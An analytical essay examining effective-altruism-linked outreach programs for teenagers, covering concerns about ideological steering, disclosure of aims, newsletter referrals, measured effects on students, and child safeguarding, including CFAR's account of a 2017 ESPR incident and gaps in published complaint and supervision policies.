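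The Atlas Fellowship was more open about its interest in AI. It named AI risk on its website and promised to help students draw their "own conclusions". Its application tested reasoning with deliberately odd questions, such as whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy our food or our music. At the 2022 program, AI alignment researchers spoke about their work. One fellow, Evan Osgood, told 34th Street Magazine that the presentation had convinced him alignment was a serious problem.

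SPARC and ESPR teach rationality with less emphasis on any cause. A former SPARC student wrote in *Atlas Fellowship why do 100 high schoolers need $50k each* that they thought the Atlas summer program had a similar structure to SPARC, so the programs may differ more in topics than in teaching. A commenter on *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* wrote that ESPR was not trying to maximize the number of students who joined EA. But a program can influence students strongly without naming a cause. Shlegeris was more worried about young people getting too involved with the rationality community than with EA, because he had seen rationalist ideas lead some people to abruptly change how they lived.

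### Are teenagers too easy to persuade?

Critics make three complaints about ideology: teenagers are too impressionable, organizers don't say plainly what they hope participants will conclude, and the follow-up leads participants into one movement. Each complaint needs different evidence, since a program could be completely open about its aims and still put too much pressure on a 16-year-old.

The first complaint is about Shlegeris writing that younger people might be "easier to convert". A commenter thought such language was especially dangerous when talking about high schoolers, because cults and near-cults had arisen in communities close to EA. Shlegeris replied that "convert" was a standard marketing term. This is a poor defence, since marketing to minors raises much the same worry.

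A former ESPR student, who had loved the program and expected it to increase the good they would do, gave a better version of the argument in the same discussion. They argued that school pupils are significantly more impressionable than university students, especially when talking to people they respect. Someone replied that teenagers will absorb somebody's values anyway, so EAs might as well share theirs carefully. The former student answered that most people never face influence this strong and deliberate, and that EA's values are "more totalizing" than the usual alternatives.

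In *Joey's quick takes*, Joey objected to outreach to anyone under 20, partly because it felt like "targeting the young/naive" when the movement's ideas should be good enough to persuade adults. Joey also admitted that hearing about EA as a teenager would have been a significant personal benefit. These views are compatible, because outreach can be good for many of the teenagers it reaches and still rely on an advantage that organizers shouldn't use.

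The organizers' main reply is that teenagers have little other guidance. Leaf argued in its appeal for 2025 that they get no structure or mentorship for exploring how to do good. Harris said in 2024 that clever students otherwise default to careers their families or peers admire, or to problems they know from the media. This is a good answer to people who think a teenager left alone would choose neutrally, but a weaker one to the former ESPR student, because a parent who recommends medicine doesn't usually also offer a community, a reading list and a view about the fate of humanity.

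Nobody in these discussions measured whether a 16-year-old is easier to persuade than a 20-year-old. The three Atlas students in the magazine feature reacted differently. Osgood now studies attacks on language models with a Penn professor and works for a nonprofit that helps Ukrainian refugees. Ratnam lives in a group house for people in AI safety. A third student disliked the movement, limited contact with it afterwards and now leads initiatives for minority students. Three students are too few to show how often teenagers are persuaded, but the third is at least a counterexample to the idea that a gifted teenager will accept whatever impressive adults present.

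### What applicants learn about the organizers' aims

The second complaint is easier to check. Leaf's *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (2023) describes how Harris advertised two programs that year, a residential one and an online history course. The landing pages didn't discuss effective altruism, but Leaf's About page and FAQ did, "for transparency". Of the 120 accepted students who filled in a consent form, 63 said they had heard of effective altruism before hearing of the program. So roughly half first encountered Leaf through a landing page and had no reason to look up its connections.

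Harris mentions having data on the objections teenagers raised to videos about EA and longtermism when they answered questions on an application form. At least some applicants therefore encountered both ideas, and could argue against them, before accepting a place. This seems considerably better than explaining the ideas in an FAQ, because nobody can apply without seeing the form.

The history course is still open to this criticism. Harris later wrote that its participants reported a bigger increase in interest in EA, and in support for positively influencing the long-term future, than those on the residential program, and saw this as a strength of the course. A 16-year-old applying to study history might reasonably want to know that the organizer will treat a growing interest in EA as a good result.

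The emphasis still varies with the audience. Leaf's 2026 flyer for schools mentions college preparation, mentorship and "selective fellowships like Non-Trivial", but not effective altruism. The EA opportunities board lists *Leaf Summer 2026* under the cause "Building effective altruism", with "Direct/increased engagement with EA" among its routes to impact. The board's editors may have chosen those labels, but Leaf and Non-Trivial themselves advertised "impact ecosystem on-ramps and next-steps referrals" to EA readers. The clearest exception is the AI course. Leaf's 2024 notice *Dilemmas and dangers in AI*, in a British directory of science activities, promised talks by people working on existential risks and mentioned former students' podcast on effective altruism and its limitations.

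Non-Trivial has had a similar gap. McIntyre (2023) told job applicants in *Head of Fellowship / Program Associate Roles* that the mission was to build a community working on the most pressing problems, "which we believe are currently existential risks like advanced AI". A scholarship listing for the fellowship, which McIntyre founded, invites teenagers to work on challenges "like artificial intelligence, biosecurity, and climate change". Both descriptions are accurate, and staff may hold a view without imposing it. But a fellow deciding between a dengue project and an AI project would benefit from knowing which one the program's staff think matters more.

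*The road you might want to take*, an EA Forum post by someone who found the movement towards the end of school, names both programs and raises the concern that a "passive prescriptivism" can take over a young person's worldview. The author credits Non-Trivial with explaining its motivations and its relationship with EA well, but argues that the promise of a community doing something important can make joining feel like an obvious choice, even when nobody has said that a student should join. More disclosure wouldn't solve this, and the author would have preferred more description of different worldviews and less prescription, particularly in discussions of AI safety.

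Press criticism of the movement's recruiting has mostly been about adults. A 2023 report in the Anchorage Daily News described how Open Philanthropy and other donors supported AI safety groups at universities. Its main example, Gabriel Mukobi, emailed Stanford students about a seminar on AI safety without mentioning EA or longtermism. Leaf's landing pages are similar, but the article doesn't cover programs for schoolchildren. It also quotes Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google's ethical AI team, who thinks the focus on hypothetical catastrophe has hijacked the discussion of present harms.

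Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, accuses the whole movement of attracting people with global poverty and then leading them to AI risk. The accusation barely involves minors. In a 2011 exchange, before any of these programs existed, a high school student asked why a careers project talked only about lives saved, and someone influential in the movement replied that this was the right public message and that existential risk was for committed members. Weiss-Blatt also quotes Jan Kulveit, who leads ESPR, but as a critic of the practice. When Kulveit joined the movement in 2016, Kulveit was uneasy that its public material stressed poverty while its core members prioritized the far future, and compared this to the structure of a conspiracy or a church.

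The charge doesn't fit Leaf's AI course, whose title mentions the danger. It fits the 2023 history course better, though a careful applicant could still have found the connection. The 2026 magazine feature is the only one of these three articles that examines programs for minors at any length, but much of it is about university clubs.

### Where the referrals lead

In 2026, Leaf and Non-Trivial reported that a question on their application forms about signing up for newsletters had brought six organizations over 15,000 subscriptions. They also reported making more than 1,500 individual referrals of alumni to opportunities at what they call high-impact organizations.

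According to Leaf's report on its winter cohort, that round produced about 7,000 newsletter subscriptions, worth an estimated $32,000 to $75,000 to the organizations that received them, or roughly $5 to $11 each. The organizations were 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, the Center for AI Safety, High-Impact Medicine, Clearer Thinking and Rational Animations. Leaf accepted only about 437 people. Even if all of them had signed up for all six newsletters, they would account for only about 2,600 subscriptions, so most must have come from teenagers Leaf rejected.

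A newsletter is easy to cancel, and these are useful introductions for a student who wants them. But a teenager competing for a place might wonder whether ticking the boxes would help, and organizers could remove that doubt by asking after the decision. Sponsorship could also create a conflict of interest. In its appeal for 2025, Leaf said it was exploring sponsorship from organizations to which it could direct applicants and its most promising fellows. In its reports for 2026, Leaf names Carina and parents as sources of money and doesn't mention such sponsors. If sponsors did pay, families should know, because a student would naturally assume that a recommended organization was the best one for them.

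The list is fairly narrow. 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can are among effective altruism's oldest organizations, and most of the others work on the movement's causes or promote similar ways of thinking. The programs also lead students to other such programs. Among the 63 accepted Leaf students who already knew of effective altruism in 2023, a third had first or mainly heard of it through Leaf or Non-Trivial. The follow-up clearly favours the movement, but it doesn't confine students to it. Former students have won awards from Fulbright, the Goldwater Scholarship and the Mercatus Center, none of which is part of the movement.

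### Did the programs change anyone?

The best evidence is still the three-month comparison of accepted applicants and those who narrowly missed out, after Leaf's 2023 residential program. Harris ran it with Michael Noetel and adjusted statistically for differences between the two groups. This is much better than asking participants whether they changed, because applicants just above and below the cutoff should be similar in ability and interest. Harris found some positive changes, but his estimate of the program's cost-effectiveness fell to about a third of the previous year's.

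The disappointing result should reassure critics somewhat, since a week with enthusiastic adults apparently didn't transform most of the students. But only 54 accepted students had returned the consent form, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Harris also thinks some of the most promising participants had gained as much from Leaf's earlier online programs or from Non-Trivial, which leaves less for a residential week to add. And three months is too short to see effects on students' choice of degree or career.

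In winter 2026, 82.5% of finalists in Leaf's online courses reported that their views on the most pressing global problems had shifted. They rated the change in their career plans at an average of 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, up from 4.7 in the previous cohort. That is slightly below the scale's midpoint of 5.5, so the typical reported change was moderate. There was no comparison group, and a 17-year-old's plans may change over five weeks anyway. The staff thought the winter students had arrived more open-minded, with fewer of them set on one degree, which would explain some of the increase even if the course had not improved.

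A funder would see 82.5% as a success, because the course exists to make students reconsider their priorities, but a critic can read it as a measure of influence. The percentage doesn't show which way students' priorities moved. If they moved from many starting points to many different conclusions, the course probably helped them think. If most of them moved towards AI risk, the course might still have given them good arguments, but the worry about steering would be much stronger. Leaf's choice of benchmarks gives critics some support, because they measure movement building as much as education. In its 2024 funding pitch, Leaf tentatively estimated that it generated engagement more cheaply than 80,000 Hours and connections more cheaply than the Centre for Effective Altruism.

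The career record is also ambiguous. Leaf and Non-Trivial mapped the careers of more than 500 recent alumni and found over 40 with a named role at an EA or AI safety organization, or about 8% if all of them are in the mapped group. The roles include staff jobs and research fellowships, but also organizing university EA groups. Eight percent of a talented group would be an excellent result at Leaf's prices for a funder who wants more people working on AI safety. A critic might point out that very few ordinary 19-year-olds have such a role.

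Self-selection weakens both readings. These students applied to a program about doing good, and Leaf chose them partly for altruism. Many had already come across EA or related sources, and some would have joined a university group without Leaf. Alumni who stayed in touch may also have careers that are easier to trace, so the 8% could be too high for alumni as a whole. The share that the programs caused is lower still.

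Older programs have the same problem. In the 2020 discussion, one commenter couldn't think of anyone in Britain or the EU who had come through SPARC, its European offshoot or SHIC and now worked full-time on EA, and guessed that the conversion rate was below 1%. Another knew of at least a couple at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. A third had looked at similar programs and was excited about the career paths of one participant in three. This commenter didn't know how much of this the programs had caused, and admitted to having had a reason to be optimistic.

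Leaf could answer part of the criticism with data it has already collected. In 2023 Harris offered to write up how participants in three programs ranked the world's problems before and after attending. Comparing those rankings with answers to the same questions from applicants who just missed a place would show which causes gained support and how much of the gain was due to the teaching.

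## Protecting minors from harm

The risks to students' safety depend more on a program's format than on its subject. At a residential camp, teenagers spend about ten days away from home with adults they may admire. In an online course, adults can still contact students privately, and it is harder to notice when a student is upset.

At ESPR, about 30 students and a dozen staff stay in a country mansion with about 20 bedrooms, so most people presumably share a room. Some of the students are adults, and PAIR, FABRIC's AI camp, accepts students up to 21. According to PAIR's *FAQs*, former participants said informal conversations and small groups were a large part of the experience. These are a good reason to attend, but they also mean a student can spend many hours with one adult without anyone thinking it odd.

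The International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children (ICMEC, 2018) lists favouritism, gifts, secrets and the testing of limits among the possible signs of grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. Talent search involves some of the same behaviour for innocent reasons. Staff pick out the most promising students, give them extra attention, and help them find money and contacts. Clear rules about private contact therefore matter more than at an ordinary summer camp, because favouring one student is a weaker warning sign.

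### The ESPR case

The best-documented failure happened at ESPR in 2017, when CFAR, a Californian nonprofit helping to run the camp, let a man from its social circle assist there. Many CFAR staff already thought he was sometimes manipulative and often dismissive of ethical norms, though CFAR says they knew of no allegations of abuse at the time.

The helper invited a student, who was a minor, to leave the camp early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He had first persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp director for permission to invite the student. Several other staff members stepped in to prevent the trip, but the student had already decided not to go.

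In September 2018, three blog posts accused the helper of abusing adults. CFAR found the accusations credible and told ESPR's students and their parents about them. The pseudonymous blogger Defender (2026) disputes the public account and considers the helper's version accurate. The criticism of CFAR concerns what the staff had noticed before the camp and an invitation that CFAR confirms, so it doesn't depend on which account is right.

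CFAR published its full account in 2019. It called the choice of helper an "obvious error" and the invitation "a clear violation of common sense ethics". It didn't believe any students had been harmed, and the invited student didn't feel harmed. After the camp, CFAR had stopped inviting the helper to youth programs but kept inviting the helper to its other events, which it came to see as a mistake. The employee who had asked for permission left in November 2018, partly because of the incident.

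There is no evidence that the helper abused anyone at ESPR, but the student's own decision seems to have mattered as much as any safeguard. A criminal record check might well have found nothing, and ICMEC warns parents that such checks can create "a false sense of security". CFAR thought just reading the helper's old online posts would have alarmed its staff, and might have shown that several communities had already expelled him.

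CFAR also admitted that it had spent too little time vetting volunteers and guests, and that it had underestimated the value of procedures that work even when someone is manipulating the staff. It adopted new policies to make it easier for employees to veto an invitation or raise a concern. Its first apology, in September 2018, hadn't mentioned ESPR. One critic who had urged CFAR's leaders to be more candid accepted that they wrote the 2019 account in good faith, but thought the six-month delay in publishing it invited suspicion.

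ESPR got a new director, Jan Kulveit, in 2019, and a new Czech organization took over its operations. The camp's FAQ doesn't connect either change with the 2017 case, and they may have had other causes. The commenter who raised the case in 2020 thought it was a strong reason not to continue this kind of outreach without good evidence that organizers had learned from it. FABRIC could provide some of that evidence by publishing its current rules for staff.

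### What the programs publish

The table lists safeguards that organizers have described publicly. For comparison, it includes the pre-university program described in the University of Edinburgh's *Safety and Support*. A dash means no public description was found, but the program may still have a policy.

| Program | Staff | Supervision | Parents | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | A safeguarding lead, named in its appeal for 2025 | — | — | — |
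| Non-Trivial | — | — | — | Feedback forms and an anonymous form |
| ESPR and PAIR | Training; some staff certified in first aid and crisis intervention | Staff meet minors at the airport | Can contact the organizers with concerns | — |
| SPARC | — | — | — | — |
| Atlas | — | — | — | — |
| Edinburgh | Vetting, compulsory safeguarding training, safeguarding leads | At least one resident assistant per 20 students; codes of conduct | Online briefing beforehand | Reporting routes for students and staff |

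No public information turned up on background checks, signed parental consent, rules about one-to-one contact or outside oversight at any of the five programs. Some of these safeguards probably exist, since venues and insurers often have their own requirements, but parents can't judge them without seeing the rules. For example, SPARC advertises chances to meet speakers "on a person-to-person level", and a parent might reasonably ask whether anyone else will be present.

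ESPR has far more adults per student than Edinburgh's minimum, which should make it easier to notice a student who is ill or unhappy. But in 2017 the risk came from one of the adults, and extra staff reduce that risk only if they are willing to challenge a colleague.

Leaf's last residential program had a more explicit safeguarding structure. *Staff and mentors needed for Leaf* (Harris, 2023) advertised for a safeguarding lead, 6 to 12 facilitators with safeguarding duties, and 8 to 20 counsellors with "low responsibilities". About 50 students were to spend a week in an Oxford college and then be paired with a mentor. The advertisement doesn't mention background checks, though a policy on them might not appear in a job advertisement.

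A bigger concern is that the safeguarding lead was responsible both for keeping participants "safe, happy, and healthy" and for helping them contribute to important problems in the long term. These goals could conflict if a student needed a break from the whole subject. A safeguarding lead should be free to recommend a break without worrying about the program's results.

Parents have their own reasons to want information. A commenter on Shlegeris's *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* thought it neglected parents' views, and imagined them objecting when a teenager gave away pocket money, changed career plans or moved abroad. Parental consent wouldn't prevent such disputes, but parents who knew a program's aims in advance would have less reason to feel deceived.

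### Who hears a complaint

ESPR and PAIR ask worried parents to contact the organizers. That works for a question about travel, but less well for a complaint about an organizer or an organizer's friend.

CFAR's experience shows how hard it is for a community to investigate its own members. In 2017 CFAR appointed a disputes panel of three unpaid volunteers, one of them a CFAR employee. A former partner of the ESPR helper brought allegations of abuse to the panel in January 2018. The panel left the allegations out of its report, citing privacy, and in April it recommended against banning him. CFAR's leaders agreed. After the blog posts appeared, the panel sent an email that named the accuser and wrongly claimed that the posts contained nothing new. CFAR then disbanded the panel.

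The complainant was an adult, so this doesn't show that any camp mishandled a student's complaint, but it is a good reason to give students a contact outside the community. The University of Cambridge's *What support is available* points online learners to a public safeguarding policy and directs those under 18 in the UK to services such as the helpline Childline. Any of these programs could publish similar contacts at almost no cost.

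### Online contact

Leaf gave up residential programs because their measured results were weak, so its move online isn't evidence that Harris thought camps were unsafe. The move removed the risks of shared accommodation, but students still have plenty of contact with strangers. Leaf offers live seminars with student mentors from Oxford, Cambridge and Ivy League universities, and access to a global community of students. Non-Trivial's foundations course includes introductory calls and discussions on Discord, a chat platform, according to Borderless' *Research Foundations Program*. Its summer fellowship adds individual mentoring from a facilitator, according to Borderless' *Research Fellows Program*. A 14-year-old at Non-Trivial can therefore meet 20-year-olds in a group chat, and unless the organizers prevent it, they can continue the conversation in private messages that staff don't see.

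In its appeal for 2025, Leaf said it planned to replace discussion calls of about five students with seminars of 10 to 30, mainly to cut costs. Its early tests suggested that this wouldn't make the experience much worse. A student in a large seminar is less likely to become dependent on one facilitator, but the facilitator is also less likely to notice when someone goes quiet.

Recruiting abroad makes it harder to respond to a problem. Leaf previously limited itself to the UK for "logistical and legal reasons", but its winter 2026 finalists came from more than 30 countries. If a student outside the UK seems to be in danger, a facilitator needs to know which local service to call.

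### Distress without misconduct

Students can become distressed even when every adult behaves well. Harris wrote in 2024 that Leaf's 2022 residential program had produced anecdotal evidence for some of the usual worries about outreach to this age group, including signs that participants felt overwhelmed. He didn't say how many were affected or whether the cause was the subject, the schedule or the people around them.

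The evidence from ESPR is similarly limited, because it is one person's impression of an unknown number of friends. The former student who loved the camp, and first went at 17, also knew people whose experiences had been "pretty negative", and said this had much more to do with rationality than with effective altruism. If this is typical, removing AI risk from the timetable wouldn't solve the problem, because students may find it more upsetting to question their own habits and beliefs than to learn about AI risk.

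Shlegeris was concerned about the effect of thinking about AI risk itself. He cited an essay by Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's leaders, on how the subject can disorient people, and suspected that younger people might be more vulnerable. He had no data on teenagers, and stories about adult rationalist groups can't substitute for it, because a ten-day camp or a weekly call is very different from living and working in a community for years.

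The most useful evidence would come from asking students about worry, sleep and hope for the future before and after lessons on extinction. Leaf's summary of its winter 2026 cohort covers completion, referrals and changes in career plans, but not distress. A student whose view of the world's problems has shifted might be excited, frightened or both.

Leaf's AI course follows its part on extinction and dystopia with a lesson that begins "You can help deal with the dangers of AI". Having something to do could make the threat easier to bear, although it could also leave a conscientious 15-year-old feeling responsible for preventing it. Someone taking the free version alone can stop before reaching that lesson, and has no facilitator to notice a change in mood.

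The University of Georgia's *Youth Mental Health Support Guide* (2024) tells staff how to approach a young person who seems troubled but isn't in crisis. They should talk to the young person in private with at least two staff members present, explain their concerns, ask open-ended questions and inform the program's leaders. Facilitators could do nearly all of this on a video call, but they would first have to notice that something is wrong.

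### What Non-Trivial's forms can miss

Non-Trivial has made the most specific claim about harm. Its team reported an "excellent safety record" for the spring 2026 foundations course because no one had reported harm from content, ideology or interpersonal dynamics on the feedback forms or an anonymous form. This is better evidence than "No major disasters!" in Leaf's appeal for 2025, and Non-Trivial deserves credit for letting students answer anonymously.

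Zero reports of harm are still compatible with some harm. Even if all 417 students who finished had filled in a form and would have reported any harm, a true harm rate of 0.7% would leave about a one in twenty chance of receiving no reports. At that rate, about 11 of the 1,600 students whom Leaf and Non-Trivial plan to teach over the next year would be harmed. If only half of those harmed would report it, the figures double to 1.4% and about 22 students. These are upper limits, and the real numbers may be much lower, but a single set of forms with no reports of harm can't show that they are.

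The forms may also have missed the students most likely to complain. Another 115 accepted students didn't finish the course, and the organizers don't say whether those students received a form. Most of them probably left because of exams or lack of time, but some may have left because they were upset.

The students who stayed had a reason to be polite in their feedback, since Non-Trivial chooses its summer fellows from the people who take the foundations course and some may have been hoping for a fellowship. An anonymous form reduces this pressure only if students trust it. The University of Oregon's *Youth Program Administration Guide* (2026) includes a graphic on overcoming barriers to reporting, which suggests that camps can't rely on young people to come forward just because a form exists.

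Forms can also miss an incident the student doesn't consider harmful. The student invited to Burning Man didn't feel harmed, and could honestly have said so on a form like Non-Trivial's. Asking whether any adult had suggested meeting outside the program would have been more likely to reveal the invitation.
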